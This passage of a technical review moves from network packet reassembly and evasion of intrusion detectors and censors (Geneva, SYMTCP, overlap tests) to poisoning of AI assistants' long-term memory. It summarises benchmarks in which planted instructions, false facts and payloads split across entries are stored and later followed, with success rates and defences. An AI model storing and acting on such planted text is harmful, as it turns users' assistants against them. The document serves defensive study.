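| 40 bytes | 5 of 8 bytes | 14 bytes | 6.0% | 9.1% |
| 40 bytes | 10 of 4 bytes | 6 bytes | 3.7% | 3.4% |

They concluded that the full check would handle about a tenth of the traffic, so a device on a 20-gigabit-per-second link would need a full check that runs at only 2 gigabits per second. If 5 percent of a million connections need records of 150 bits each, the fast check needs 7.5 megabits of memory, which fits on a chip.

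The savings varied more between networks than this suggests. With 30-byte signatures split into five pieces, 11.8 percent of the bytes in a large company's traffic went to the full check. On a 20-gigabit link, that would be almost 2.4 gigabits per second, more than the proposed full check could handle. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, only 3.1 percent of bytes went to the full check, but 21 percent of connections needed a record.

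The simulations also left out the search for pieces, because privacy restrictions made it hard to obtain recordings with packet contents. The results therefore count only connections diverted for small or out-of-order packets. Legitimate traffic that happened to contain a piece would add to the load.

Small pieces look best in the table but are the most likely to match by chance. Varghese and colleagues set a minimum of four bytes because random data would rarely match a piece that long, but they warned that real data is not random. For example, every mail connection that opens with "HELO" would match a piece with those four letters. Chance matches also increase with the number of signatures. If a device had 10,000 signatures and cut each into ten different four-byte pieces, random data would match one about every 43,000 bytes, so an ordinary large download would go to the full check.

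### Honest traffic with small packets

Many legitimate programs send small packets. In a traditional remote login, each keystroke can travel in its own packet. With signatures split into three pieces, Split-Detect would divert such a connection to the full check at the second keystroke. Diversion has little effect on the user, because the full check blocks the connection only if it finds conflicting data or a near match. But the operator must give the full check enough capacity to handle all such connections.

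Dharmapurikar and Paxson found a more unusual case in the company's traffic. A web server sent a single item in several hundred six-byte chunks, and so many were lost that one connection had 85 gaps at once. Their device would allow only one gap and drop the packets that opened others, so the item would arrive slowly. Split-Detect would divert the connection and reassemble it in full.

An attacker can also imitate this traffic by sending many small packets with no attack in them, which would fill the full check with useless work. Honest traffic may already use most of the full check's capacity, so she would not need to add much. If the fast check ran out of memory, Varghese and colleagues planned for it to divert every new connection that sent a small packet. That would put still more load on the full check, and they did not calculate how large an attack it could withstand. The full check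 also has to store incomplete data like any other reassembler, so it would need limits like those in the 2005 design.

### Attacks with no fixed signature

The 2005 design reassembles the stream without using signatures, then passes it to any analysis program, which can look for exact strings, flexible patterns or unusual behaviour. Split-Detect, however, needs a string to cut up, and the counting argument depends on the string's length.

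Signatures that allow either of two letters, or any single character, at a position can still work because their length stays the same. For two strings separated by any amount of text, Varghese and colleagues proposed copying the packet that contains the first string and diverting the connection when the second appears. In a preliminary study of signatures from a commercial product and the antivirus program ClamAV, they found that 60 to 80 percent fitted the forms they could handle. They also argued that exact strings are often enough just after a new worm appears, when operators need to block one known attack.

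The remaining 20 to 40 percent would still need reassembly. An attack that the device recognizes only by its behaviour has no pieces to search for, and neither does an instruction in ordinary language, because a writer can word it in many ways.

*Counting Bloom Filters for Pattern Matching and Anti-Evasion at the Wire Speed*, a later article in *IEEE Network*, also aimed to detect split signatures without reassembly and noted that few others had tried. Meanwhile, full reassembly became faster. In *Achieving 100Gbps Intrusion Prevention on a Single Server*, Zhao, Sadok and colleagues (2020) presented Pigasus, which inspects 100 gigabits per second using a reprogrammable chip and an average of five processor cores. A blog summary, *Achieving 100Gbps intrusion prevention on a single server* (2020), says that Pigasus puts TCP packets in order at full link speed while keeping records for 100,000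 connections. That is five times the speed Varghese and colleagues aimed for, but with a tenth as many connections.

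## 2019 to 2025: automated and exhaustive tests of reassembly

A monitor can reassemble every stream at full link speed and still miss an attack if it puts the pieces together differently from the host. Until 2019 researchers mostly looked for such differences by hand, reading source code or thinking up awkward packets to send. Programs then took over much of the search. The tools of 2019 and 2020 were good at finding new ways to mislead a monitor but could not show that none remained. In April 2025 Aubard and colleagues published tests of every way two chunks can overlap. In August they extended the tests to three chunks and found that the rules for two often failed to predict the result.

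### Evolving ways past a censor

Much of the automated work came from research on internet censorship. China's Great Firewall mostly inspects copies of packets, as a NIDS does. When it finds a forbidden word, it sends forged reset messages that end the connection. A user who wants to reach a censored page has to evade the monitor, as the attacker did in the 1998 tests, so a tool that helps the user also tests the monitor.

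Bock, Hughey and colleagues (2019), in *Geneva*, presented a genetic algorithm, a program that improves candidate solutions by repeated trial, selection and random change. It runs on the user's computer:

1. Geneva creates a set of random strategies (200 in the tests on real censors). Each strategy combines four basic operations: dropping a packet, duplicating it, changing a header field and splitting it.
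2. It tries each strategy by requesting a forbidden page through the censor. A strategy scores well if the connection finishes normally.
3. Strategies with high scores are more likely to survive into the next round, where Geneva combines some of them and alters others at random.
4. Once a strategy works, Geneva deducts points for extra packets and operations, which favours simpler versions.

According to the University of Maryland's *What is Geneva?*, the key to the method is its scoring, which steers the search toward strategies that keep the TCP connection working. Bock and colleagues also tried generating strategies purely at random. They found one working strategy in 100,000 attempts, and only after specifying which packets to alter, whereas Geneva never needed more than 10,000 attempts to find one.

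Geneva was first tested against 11 simulated censors, where it rediscovered 30 of 36 previously published strategies. The other six needed abilities that it lacked, such as waiting between packets. Against the Great Firewall, it succeeded in 23 of 27 runs, and a run usually took four to eight hours.

Most of the strategies that worked in China made the censor lose track of the connection, either by treating it as closed or by expecting the wrong sequence numbers. Ptacek and Newsham had called this desynchronization. Other strategies only split the request into segments, with no overlap or false data. This was enough to defeat the censors that Bock and colleagues tested in India and Kazakhstan. In China it could work even when the forbidden word stayed whole inside one segment. Bock and colleagues suspected that the censor no longer recognized the data as a web request, but said they did not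 fully understand why.

Geneva found little about overlaps. Aubard and colleagues write that it found no overlapping sequences, but Bock and colleagues report that some of the strategies it evolved against the simulated censors exploit conflicting data. According to both papers, such strategies had largely stopped working against the Great Firewall by then.

The lack of overlap strategies among Geneva's results does not show that a monitor handles overlaps correctly. Geneva concentrates on the first strategies that work, and Bock and colleagues note that nothing in the basic method makes it search for different ones afterwards. They added an option that bars a header field from later runs if it keeps appearing in successful strategies. This broadens the search but does not produce a list of what Geneva has and has not tried.

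### Working backwards from the host's code

In *SYMTCP* (2020), Wang, Zhu and colleagues automated most of the source-code search that Ptacek and Newsham had done in 1998. The newer team still marked by hand the 38 points where the TCP code of Linux 4.9.3 discards a packet, then used symbolic execution to find packets that reach those points.

Symbolic execution runs a program with unknowns in place of actual values. For example, if the code drops any packet whose sequence number is below 100, the tool follows both branches and records "below 100" for one and "100 or more" for the other. After many such branches, a solver finds header values that satisfy all the conditions recorded along one path. The researchers then know whether Linux will drop or accept a packet with those values, and can check whether a monitor does the same.

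The tool took about an hour to generate 56,787 test cases, each with a sequence of up to three packets. Wang and colleagues sampled 10,000 of these and, in each, sent data containing a forbidden word after the generated packets. Zeek 2.6 missed the word in 6,082 cases, Snort 2.9.13 in 652, and the Great Firewall in 4,587.

These are counts of test cases, many of which share a cause. When Wang and colleagues grouped them, they found a much smaller number of weaknesses, including 14 they had not found in earlier work. Snort missed far fewer than Zeek, partly because it imitates the TCP behaviour of particular operating systems, but its Linux setting still differed from the version of Linux they analysed.

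Most of the disagreements were about whether to accept a packet. The monitors accepted resets and closing messages that Linux ignores, or applied slightly different limits to timestamps. Snort also discarded everything before a byte marked urgent, which matches neither "robot" nor "root", the readings Handley and colleagues had described.

Wang and colleagues found only one disagreement over overlapping data, in Zeek. Aubard and colleagues explain that Wang's method cannot represent cases where a later packet changes how the host treats data it has already stored, and many overlaps depend on this. The test cases also came from Linux alone. Some of Wang's team later built Themis, a tool that compares TCP implementations with one another. It found no overlap differences, but all the implementations tested were versions of Linux and may have shared one reassembly policy.

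Zhang and colleagues also criticized these methods in *StateDiver* (2022). They wrote that manual inspection scales poorly, that symbolic execution leads to an explosion in the number of program paths, and that the feedback guiding random testing is inappropriate. They built StateDiver by adapting Geneva to look for abnormal states inside Snort and Suricata. According to Aubard and colleagues, it found one technique that used fragments and segments, and that technique was fairly complicated.

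### Listing every overlap of two chunks

The possible overlaps can be listed without searching for them. James Allen's 1983 algebra of time intervals lists the 13 possible relations between any two intervals. Aubard and colleagues applied it to the byte positions of two chunks and used the order of arrival to distinguish the older from the newer. In four of the relations the chunks do not overlap, because they are adjacent or have a gap between them. The other nine are all the possible overlaps, which Novak and Sturges had already found by hand.

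They ran all nine on recent versions of Windows, Debian (a Linux system), FreeBSD, OpenBSD and Solaris. The table shows which data each system kept when it received an isolated pair of overlapping IPv4 fragments. OpenBSD gave the same results as FreeBSD.

| Position of the newer fragment | Windows and Linux | Solaris | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same start and end as the older | newer | newer | newer |
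| Same start, ends later | newer | newer | newer |
| Same start, ends earlier | older | older | older |
| Starts earlier, same end | newer | newer | newer |
| Starts later, same end | neither | neither | neither |
| Starts earlier, ends later | newer | newer | newer |
| Starts later, ends earlier | older | older | older |
| Starts earlier, ends earlier | neither | older | newer |
| Starts later, ends later | neither | older | older |

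The systems agree in the first seven rows and differ only in the bottom two, where each fragment extends beyond the other at one end. In the first seven rows, except the fifth, they keep the longer fragment when it completely covers the other, and the newer one when both cover the same bytes. In the fifth row, none of them completed the packet. Aubard and colleagues suggest that the hosts dropped the newer fragment, which was marked as the last.

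They then repeated the comparison for IPv6 and TCP, and tested Suricata 7.0.4, Snort 3.1.83 and Zeek 6.2.0 in the same way. They set Suricata and Snort to use each host's reassembly policy, but Zeek does not have this option. With nine overlaps and four families of operating systems, each monitor could differ from the hosts in up to 36 cases per protocol.

| Protocol | Suricata | Snort | Zeek |
|---|---|---|---|
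| IPv4 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| IPv6 | 9 | 6 | 28 |
| TCP | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The paper's individual results for Zeek on IPv6 appear to add up to 26 mismatches, two fewer than its summary gives. That is still by far the most of any system tested.

### Why per-host policies helped most with TCP

Zeek's single TCP rule matches Windows in all nine cases but differs from FreeBSD in three and from Linux and Solaris in four each. For TCP, Suricata and Snort differ only from Solaris, and only when two segments cover exactly the same bytes. Their TCP policies date from 2007, and the way operating systems resolve a pair of overlapping segments has changed little since then.

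Per-host policies helped Suricata very little with IPv4 fragments. It had eight mismatches, while Zeek, which uses one policy for all hosts, had nine. This is partly because the fragment policies date from 2005, and Windows and Linux have since changed their behaviour. When Aubard and colleagues repeated Novak's combined test, both systems ignored all the overlapping fragments.

Novak had used only the combined test for fragments, and that test was a source of error. When Aubard and colleagues tested each overlap separately, the results changed for six of the nine overlaps on Windows and Linux, and for three of the nine on FreeBSD and Solaris. They recommend that monitors use the results of the separate tests, which depend less on context.

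Some mismatches were programming errors. Suricata and Snort based their policies for BSD hosts on the same study, but only Snort's matched FreeBSD in all nine IPv4 cases. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists Suricata's errors as CVE-2024-32867.

The danger depends more on the kind of mismatch than on the number, because an attacker needs only one. In all of Snort's mismatches on fragments, Snort reassembled data that the host ignored, which allows insertion attacks, such as triggering false alarms, but not evasion. Suricata was open to evasion when protecting FreeBSD over IPv4, and both Suricata and Snort were open to it when protecting Solaris over TCP. Zeek was open to evasion for FreeBSD over IPv4, for every operating system family over IPv6, and, over TCP, for every family except Windows.

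The choice of test can also make hosts look more compliant with IPv6's ban on overlapping fragments than they are. Windows, Linux and FreeBSD reassembled nothing in the combined test, as the standard requires, but each reassembled six of the nine overlaps in the separate tests, where Solaris reassembled eight. Di Paolo and colleagues had already found in 2023 that none of the operating systems they tested followed the rule.

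### Listing every arrangement of three chunks

Suricata and Snort compare each new chunk with the stored ones, one at a time, and apply the rule for that pair. This assumes that rules for two chunks also work for longer sequences. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues tested this assumption in *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025) with a program called PYROLYSE.

Three chunks form three pairs, and assigning one of the 13 relations to each pair gives 2,197 combinations. Most of these are contradictory. For example, if the first chunk ends before the second begins, and the second ends before the third begins, the third cannot come before the first. PYROLYSE uses another program to remove the contradictory combinations, which leaves 409 possible arrangements.

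The researchers also varied what surrounds the overlap. They added a chunk before it in the stream, after it, or both, and sent these extra chunks earlier or later than the overlapping ones. This gave 11 settings for TCP and 42 for IP, because for IP they also had to choose which of several overlapping fragments to mark as the last.

As in Novak's tests, the checksum was correct whichever blocks the host kept. Each block now also carried its position, so a misplaced block revealed an error immediately.

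They tested operating systems, monitors, network software for small devices, and network cards that handle TCP in hardware. They counted versions of an operating system separately if their behaviour differed. They found 15 different behaviours among 18 implementations of IPv4, 14 among 20 of IPv6, and 14 among 23 of TCP.

This variety is a problem for per-host policies. Three of the small-device and specialized implementations (picoTCP, uIP and mirage-tcpip) do not accept TCP segments that overlap data they already have. None of Snort's thirteen TCP policies is designed for such software.

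Policies also change with updates. Over ten years, five of the six operating system families changed how they handled at least one of the protocols. Between Debian 8 and Debian 9, only 44 percent of the IPv4 tests kept the same result. For TCP, 99 percent did, and all the changes were in tests with three chunks, so testing only pairs of chunks would have missed them.

### Why pairs do not predict triples

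Aubard and colleagues compared Suricata and Snort with four recent operating systems, using TCP and the correct policy for each host. With two segments, both monitors agreed with Windows, Debian and OpenBSD in every case and disagreed with Solaris in one. With three segments, they disagreed in many of the 409 arrangements:

| Host | Suricata | Snort |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | 12 | 0 |
| Debian 12 | 21 | 15 |
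| OpenBSD 7.6 | 30 | 42 |
| Solaris 11.4 | 40 | 36 |

One cause is that a host may join stored segments to save memory. The source code of Linux 6.1, which Debian 12 uses, contains a function that seems to do this. Joining two segments changes where the stored data begins and ends, though not its contents, and the rule for overlaps depends on those positions.

Suppose B runs Debian 12 and has not yet received byte 101, so it has to store what follows:

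1. A sends "AT" as bytes 102–103.
2. A sends "00" as bytes 104–105.
3. A sends "TACK" as bytes 104–107.
4. A sends the missing byte 101.

When two segments start at the same byte and the newer is longer, Linux keeps the newer data. A monitor that compares "00" with "TACK" applies this rule and reassembles "ATTACK". But B, which runs Linux, has already joined "AT" and "00" into "AT00", which starts earlier than "TACK". Linux keeps the older data in that case, so B reassembles "AT00CK". The monitor therefore raises a false alert even though its rule for each pair of segments is correct.

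Aubard and colleagues tried to fix the pair rules by adding such mechanisms. They wrote 12 algorithms for IP and six for TCP, which differed in whether they joined chunks, when they trimmed an arriving chunk, and, for IP, what they dropped when a host ignored an overlap. They then checked whether any of them reproduced a stack's results for three chunks.

A "stack" here is one implementation of one protocol, so an operating system can count three times, once each for IPv4, IPv6 and TCP. Versions that behave differently count separately. The total of 61 includes the three monitors with their default policies.

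| Protocol | Stacks | Matched by pair rules alone | Matched by an extended algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| IPv6 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| TCP | 23 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 61 | 7 | 25 |

The seven matches for pair rules alone come from an easier check that ignored bytes covered by all three chunks. Most of the stacks that passed behave very simply, either keeping the oldest data or ignoring every overlap. The extended algorithms did better on a harder task but still failed to explain 36 of the 61.

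The unexplained stacks may use mechanisms that the researchers did not include, or have quirks of their own. A developer could instead give the monitor a table of results for all 409 arrangements, but these involve only three chunks, so the table would not cover an attack that uses four.

Aubard and colleagues therefore recommend that configurable monitors keep their pair rules and raise an alert whenever more than two chunks overlap. The proposal is modest and close to what Ptacek and Newsham suggested in 1998.

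### The errors PYROLYSE found

The tests also uncovered eight errors in which a program did not work as intended. Three of them could let an attack past a monitor's signatures:

- Suricata left gaps in reassembled IP packets and could not search the missing data. Depending on the policy, this affected between 93 and 801 test cases. The researchers traced it to a wrong packet length and a loop that stopped too early. It is the error for which they cite CVE-2024-32867.
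- Snort left similar gaps when a third fragment overlapped two earlier ones. It calculated how much of the third fragment to remove, then overwrote that number while dealing with the next overlap.
- Suricata's TCP reassembly included data from beyond a gap that had not yet closed.

OpenBSD sometimes treated an IPv4 packet as complete before processing its last fragment, which cut the packet short. A 2018 change meant to protect against denial of service introduced the bug. The new code kept a count of gaps to check whether a packet was complete, instead of going through the list of fragments, and the result was wrong for 14 arrangements of three fragments.

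Three more errors, one each in OpenBSD, lwIP and mirage-tcpip, left some TCP connections open after the tester tried to close them, which could use up a host's resources. The last error was in Suricata's log, which showed some data twice. This did not affect detection, but it could lead an analyst to dismiss a real alert as false.

By August 2025, developers had fixed five of the eight errors at least in part. OpenBSD corrected its IPv4 error in version 7.7 and planned to include its TCP fix in version 7.8. Suricata partly fixed the gaps in IP packets from version 7.0.5 and corrected the log in 7.0.7, but its developers did not reply to the researchers' report that some bugs remained. Snort's developers had not responded to a report first sent in November 2023. The errors in lwIP and mirage-tcpip also remained, though mirage-tcpip's developers were investigating.

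The wider disagreements persisted in newer releases. The August tests used Suricata 7.0.9, Snort 3.7.1.0 and Zeek 7.1.1, all later than the versions in the April paper. With default settings, neither Suricata nor Snort fully matched any operating system on fragments. Snort's default fragment policy is named "linux", yet its results differed from current Debian's in 66 percent of the IPv4 tests. Aubard and colleagues used the defaults because they expected many real sites to do the same, given the work of configuring a large network.

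### From the laboratory to real networks

These tests show that an attacker could exploit a mismatch, but not that anyone has done so, and none of them measured how often attackers use overlaps. The most recent study of overlapping fragments in real traffic that Aubard and colleagues knew of was from 2008, and it examined only some fragments that covered exactly the same bytes.

The path between attacker and host can also change the result. Some devices drop fragments or reassemble them before forwarding, which removes the ambiguity as a normalizer would. Packets may arrive in a different order, turning one kind of overlap into another. Network cards can combine segments before the operating system processes them, so the researchers turned this feature off, and hosts that leave it on may behave differently from those they tested.

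Conversely, a real installation can be weaker than the one in the laboratory. The August paper describes a thesis by Oprea that tested Suricata on Ubuntu with settings from a high-performance guide. Oprea found exploitable IPv6 attacks when Suricata protected Windows 10, OpenBSD 7.4 or FreeBSD 14.0.

### Encryption and larger greetings

Correct reassembly gives a monitor the bytes the sender transmitted, but on most web connections those bytes are now encrypted. TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, encrypts data before TCP cuts it into segments. If the request containing "phf" travels over TLS, the monitor can reassemble every segment correctly and still find nothing that matches the signature. For the same reason, the overlap attacks that Aubard and colleagues describe need unencrypted data.

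They make an exception for the start of a connection, when the two sides exchange messages to agree on encryption keys. A monitor can read parts of these messages, often including the website's name. An attacker could use overlaps there to corrupt the monitor's record of the site's certificate or of the encryption methods on offer.

To search the rest, a site must inspect the data on the host or decrypt it at a proxy in the traffic path. The proxy accepts the connection and opens another to the host, so the host receives the data as the proxy reassembled it. This removes the reassembly ambiguity, but the site must trust the proxy with the contents of its encrypted traffic.

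The greetings have also grown because browsers have begun to add keys designed to resist future quantum computers. These keys are much larger than the older kind. A widely used combination of old and new keys takes 1,216 bytes, and the rest of the greeting usually takes several hundred. A typical packet has room for about 1,460 bytes of TCP data, so TCP splits the greeting into two segments.

When Google turned on such keys by default in desktop versions of Chrome in 2024, some connections failed because certain servers and network devices read the first packet as if it were the whole greeting. This had worked for years because greetings were small enough to fit in one packet, and it failed on ordinary traffic, without any attack.

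Bock and colleagues had exploited the same mistake in 2019. Kazakhstan was then intercepting encrypted connections to certain websites, and its system failed to recognize a greeting split across segments. A device can avoid this mistake just by joining segments that arrive in order, which all four products in the 1998 tests could already do.

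## Which network lessons apply to screening an assistant's memory

Screening each entry in an AI assistant's memory separately assumes that a single entry contains everything needed to judge it. The network devices that failed on Chrome's larger greetings relied on much the same assumption about single packets. Tests published in 2026 show that harm can also depend on several entries together, and that several common screens catch such cases less often than they catch a single harmful entry. Some of the remedies from network research can also be applied to memory, though most have been tested far less on memory than on packets.

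### From one session to a later prompt

A language model works from the text in its prompt, so an assistant needs a separate store to remember anything between sessions. Information passes through that store in four steps:

1. Session: The assistant works on a task. It reads the user's messages, and often web pages, emails, files and the output of tools.
2. Writing: A language model summarizes the session or extracts facts from it, which produces candidate entries.
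3. Screening: A filter or a second model may judge each candidate and reject some.
4. Retrieval: In a later session, a search selects entries that seem relevant to the new request and adds them to the prompt.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four channels through which an assistant writes to its memory. It may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a standing policy to save useful information, condense a conversation that has grown too long, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the last three channels, the model decides what the entry contains. They add that whatever the model writes is usually stored without screening.

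Memory stores also differ in format. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared a store that keeps each message whole, one that splits messages into single facts, and one that adds summaries to the original text. A sentence from a web page may therefore reach a later prompt word for word, in part, or in the assistant's own words.

The model that receives the retrieved entries corresponds to the application on a network host. It combines what it reads, which is much of the point of having a memory. If one entry records that Ana is the user's sister and another that Ana's birthday is 4 May, the model can work out the sister's birthday, which neither entry gives alone. Screening each entry separately cannot examine such a conclusion, just as searching each packet separately cannot find a string split between packets. Each entry may look ordinary even when the conclusion is harmful.

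### Two studies of single payloads

Dash and colleagues considered an attacker who cannot reach the memory directly but can place text where the assistant will read it. They defined six classes of attack and built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. They ran it on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same language model in both.

Their attack success rate is the share of cases that leave an entry in memory with the same meaning as the attacker's instruction, as judged by a model. Their retrieval success rate is the share of those successful cases in which the assistant's response in a later session reflects the instruction.

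| What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later followed | Hermes: stored | Hermes: later followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A command that depends on the user's reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A repeated claim | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| A false record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
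| A harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Across the two agents, attack success averaged 50.46 percent and retrieval success 41.05 percent, but the results varied widely. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that changed a later response, which was about 0.5 percent for false facts given to OpenClaw and about 70 percent for conditional commands given to Hermes. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' design. Hermes writes to memory more readily and loads its stored memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls for it.

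They also tested four existing detectors of prompt injection, the practice of hiding instructions in text that an assistant reads. The best, PromptArmor, flagged 67.67 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless inputs. It caught 84 percent of attacks with recognizable command patterns but only 42.5 percent of those without. DataFilter flagged 23 percent of attacks and 53 percent of harmless inputs. These detectors examine the incoming text before the assistant writes an entry, so their results are better evidence of the limits of input filters than of the limits of screens that examine the entries themselves.

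In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed payloads for longer. A payload is the content an attacker wants the assistant to store. They built 155 sequences of tasks covering office work, travel, banking and team messaging, and ran them with five memory systems. In each run, they appended one payload to one tool result, then let the assistant continue with ordinary tasks.

Three of their measures matter here. Insertion success is the share of runs in which the memory holds some recognizable part of the payload after that session. Retrieval success is the share of later sessions in which such content comes back from memory, whether or not the assistant acts on it. Dash and colleagues use "retrieval success" for a different quantity, so the two are not comparable. Behavioural reach is the share of runs in which the assistant carries out the attacker's objective in at least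 one later session. The table covers the 93 sequences that each stay within one kind of task. The last column shows behavioural reach for payloads that an automated process had tuned to each memory system.

| Memory system | Insertion success | Retrieval success | Behavioural reach | Reach, tuned payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
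| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

Filling the memory beforehand with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation weakened the attacks, but they still reached later tasks in four of the five systems. Yang and colleagues left testing defences for future work.

Neither study tests payloads split across several entries. Each MPBench case has one payload, and an attack counts as successful only if a single entry carries the instruction. Repeated claims are the closest case, but each copy is complete. MemoryDojo labels a payload "fragmented" when only part of it survived, not when an attacker divided it.

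### Payloads spread over several entries

Gao and colleagues tested divided payloads. Of the 1,227 cases in their MemPoison benchmark, 353 contain one openly harmful entry and 253 depend on several entries that each seem plausible. In the other 621, one entry takes effect only in a particular later situation. They ran the cases on ten language models and measured how often the response matched the attacker's aim.

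| Defence | One harmful entry | Several entries | One entry, later trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Check for conflict with trusted entries | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judges each entry | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Filter for unusual content | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Rank less trusted sources lower | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Conflict check, content filter and ranking together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

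The conflict check stopped about nine-tenths of the attacks that use one harmful entry, but only a little over half of those that use several. This drop is the most direct evidence for the parallel with packets. The check still did better than four network products tested in 1998, which missed every fragmented attack the testers sent.

Dividing a payload is also harder in language than in network traffic, where a sender can cut a packet at any permitted point and the bytes will still join up. Gao and colleagues had to repair or discard many of their draft cases because the entries seemed natural separately but did not produce the intended effect together. The attack also fails if the later search misses one of the entries. With screens at the writing step, 38.6 percent of the divided payloads entered the memory, but the later search did not return them as a complete set. The benchmark does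 not measure how often real attackers try this.

### Judge what the assistant will read

Ptacek and Newsham's central point was that a monitor has to interpret traffic as the host does. For assistant memory, that means screening the entries that reach the prompt, which can differ a good deal from what is stored. In one of Yang and colleagues' banking runs, Graphiti stored the payload exactly, but the facts it returned for the next request omitted it. An alert on the stored text would flag words the model never received, much like insertion on a network. A summary written after screening creates the opposite problem, because the model reads unscreened text.

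These cases favour a check at retrieval, when both the entries and the request are available. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, designed one that compares entries with one another:

1. The assistant retrieves several entries related to the request, four in most of the tests.
2. For each entry, the model writes out the reasoning that follows from that entry and the request.
3. The defence compares these lines of reasoning and drops any entry whose reasoning departs too far from the rest.
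4. It saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" and checks the assistant's later plans against it.

The abstract of *A-MemGuard* claims that the defense cuts attack success by over 95 percent. That matches the retrieval stage of a test on medical records, where attack success fell from 100 percent to about 2 percent or less. Over the whole task, it fell from 100 percent to between 6 and 36 percent, depending on the model and the search system. On general-knowledge questions, attack success fell less, in one case from 48 to 43 percent. Accuracy on harmless tasks ranged from 12 points worse to 14 points better.

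The method depends on most entries being harmless, since the majority sets the standard. Comparing more entries lowered attack success over the whole task, in one configuration from 42 percent with two retrieved entries to 4 percent with eight. But each line of reasoning starts from a single entry, so the comparison does not directly test what the entries imply together. The method is therefore better suited to detecting an entry that becomes harmful with a particular request than a payload divided among entries.

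*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results from a separate test of five attacks on how an assistant turns experiences into memory. The test counted only questions that the assistant answered correctly both without memory and with clean memory. An adapted version of A-MemGuard reduced average attack success from 58.8 to 50.6 percent. Most of that reduction came from attacks that change the order in which the assistant processes its experiences, whose success fell from 56.8 to 21.4 percent. When every experience was genuine and the attack changed only which ones the assistant kept, success rose slightly, from 68.9 to 69.9 percent.

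### Keep state for each source

A TCP monitor can collect the segments of one connection because the packets carry addresses and port numbers. The 2005 reassembly design also limited how much buffer space each outside host could occupy. A memory screen can group entries and limit sources in the same way only if each entry records who wrote it and what text it came from. Dash and colleagues found that current systems have no robust way to do this.

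Such records seem to help where they exist. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for groups of entries that share a writer, arrive in a burst or come from similar contexts. This group check found at least 93 percent of the poisoned entries with each of two language models, while a judge that examined entries one at a time found 31 percent with one model and none with the other. The attacks were coordinated, and coordinated attacks leave such traces, so the result may not extend to an attacker whose entries have nothing visible in common.

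In Gao and colleagues' tests, ranking entries by source reduced the success rate of divided payloads from 51.7 to 17.0 percent but barely affected single harmful entries. A likely reason is that lowering the rank of just one part of a divided payload can prevent the assistant from retrieving the whole payload.

Recording who wrote each memory entry can hide where its content came from, because the assistant rewrites what it reads. If it summarizes a web page and stores the summary, the assistant is recorded as the writer. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore signs every entry and records which earlier entries influenced it. The assistant can still recall an entry derived from an outside source, but it cannot use that entry to justify a sensitive action such as a payment.

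In their controlled tests, this stopped all three kinds of attack, while signatures alone stopped one. The tests used fixed, scripted behaviour instead of live models, so they show that the mechanism works when the record of influence is good. Estimating influence is the difficult part. In one scenario, the estimated strength of a link starts at 0.9 and falls by 30 percent with each rewriting, reaching about 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold set for one rewriting, the system could then lose track of the source, and a lower threshold will restrict more harmless entries.

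Some memories also store links between entries, and an attacker can add links to steer searches. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) proposes that a link written by someone other than the searcher should count only if it touches its writer's own records. On harmless queries, this rule changed the share of relevant records among the top five results by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. It also requires the system to record who wrote each link.

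### Restrict entries to typed fields

The 2001 normalizer removed ambiguity by rewriting packets before the host received them. A memory system could similarly store a date, a number or a choice from a fixed list instead of free text. For example, a preferred-language field that accepts only listed languages can't store an instruction.

*PerMIT*, as *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it, partly takes this approach. Values from the assistant's surroundings pass through an interface with a finite set of forms, and each confirmation applies to an exact value and a particular tool. Other evidence is indirect, because it comes from stores that still hold sentences rather than true typed fields. Gao and colleagues found that a store of separate facts resisted attacks better than one that kept whole messages. Mem0, which extracts facts from each session, had the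 lowest insertion success rate in MemoryDojo, though tuned payloads raised it from 61 to 77 percent.

Restricting data to fixed fields would lose more in an assistant's memory than on a network, because it would remove most of the explanations and circumstances that make the memory useful. A field can also hold a correctly formatted but wrong value, such as another person's account number. Typed fields therefore make the most sense for the few values that control payments, recipients or access, with free text kept out of those decisions.

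### Send suspicious groups to a costlier check

Split-Detect applied a quick test to every packet and reserved full reassembly for connections that looked suspicious. MemShield similarly starts with a quick check that uses only the entries' metadata, such as writer and time, and needs no language model. This check decides the clear cases, and only borderline groups go to a judging model. Deshmukh and Das report that this approach cut calls to the judge by 67.8 percent and raised the median share of attacks found from 30 to 100 percent across four language models, three search systems and four datasets.

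Split-Detect came with a proof that, under certain assumptions, divided signatures would reach the full check. MemShield's guarantee covers only false alarms, which should affect at most about 8.2 percent of harmless groups on average, and sets no limit on missed attacks. A quick first check therefore still saves work when screening assistant memory, but without the assurance that it will catch every attack.

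### Limit the state, and choose carefully what to discard

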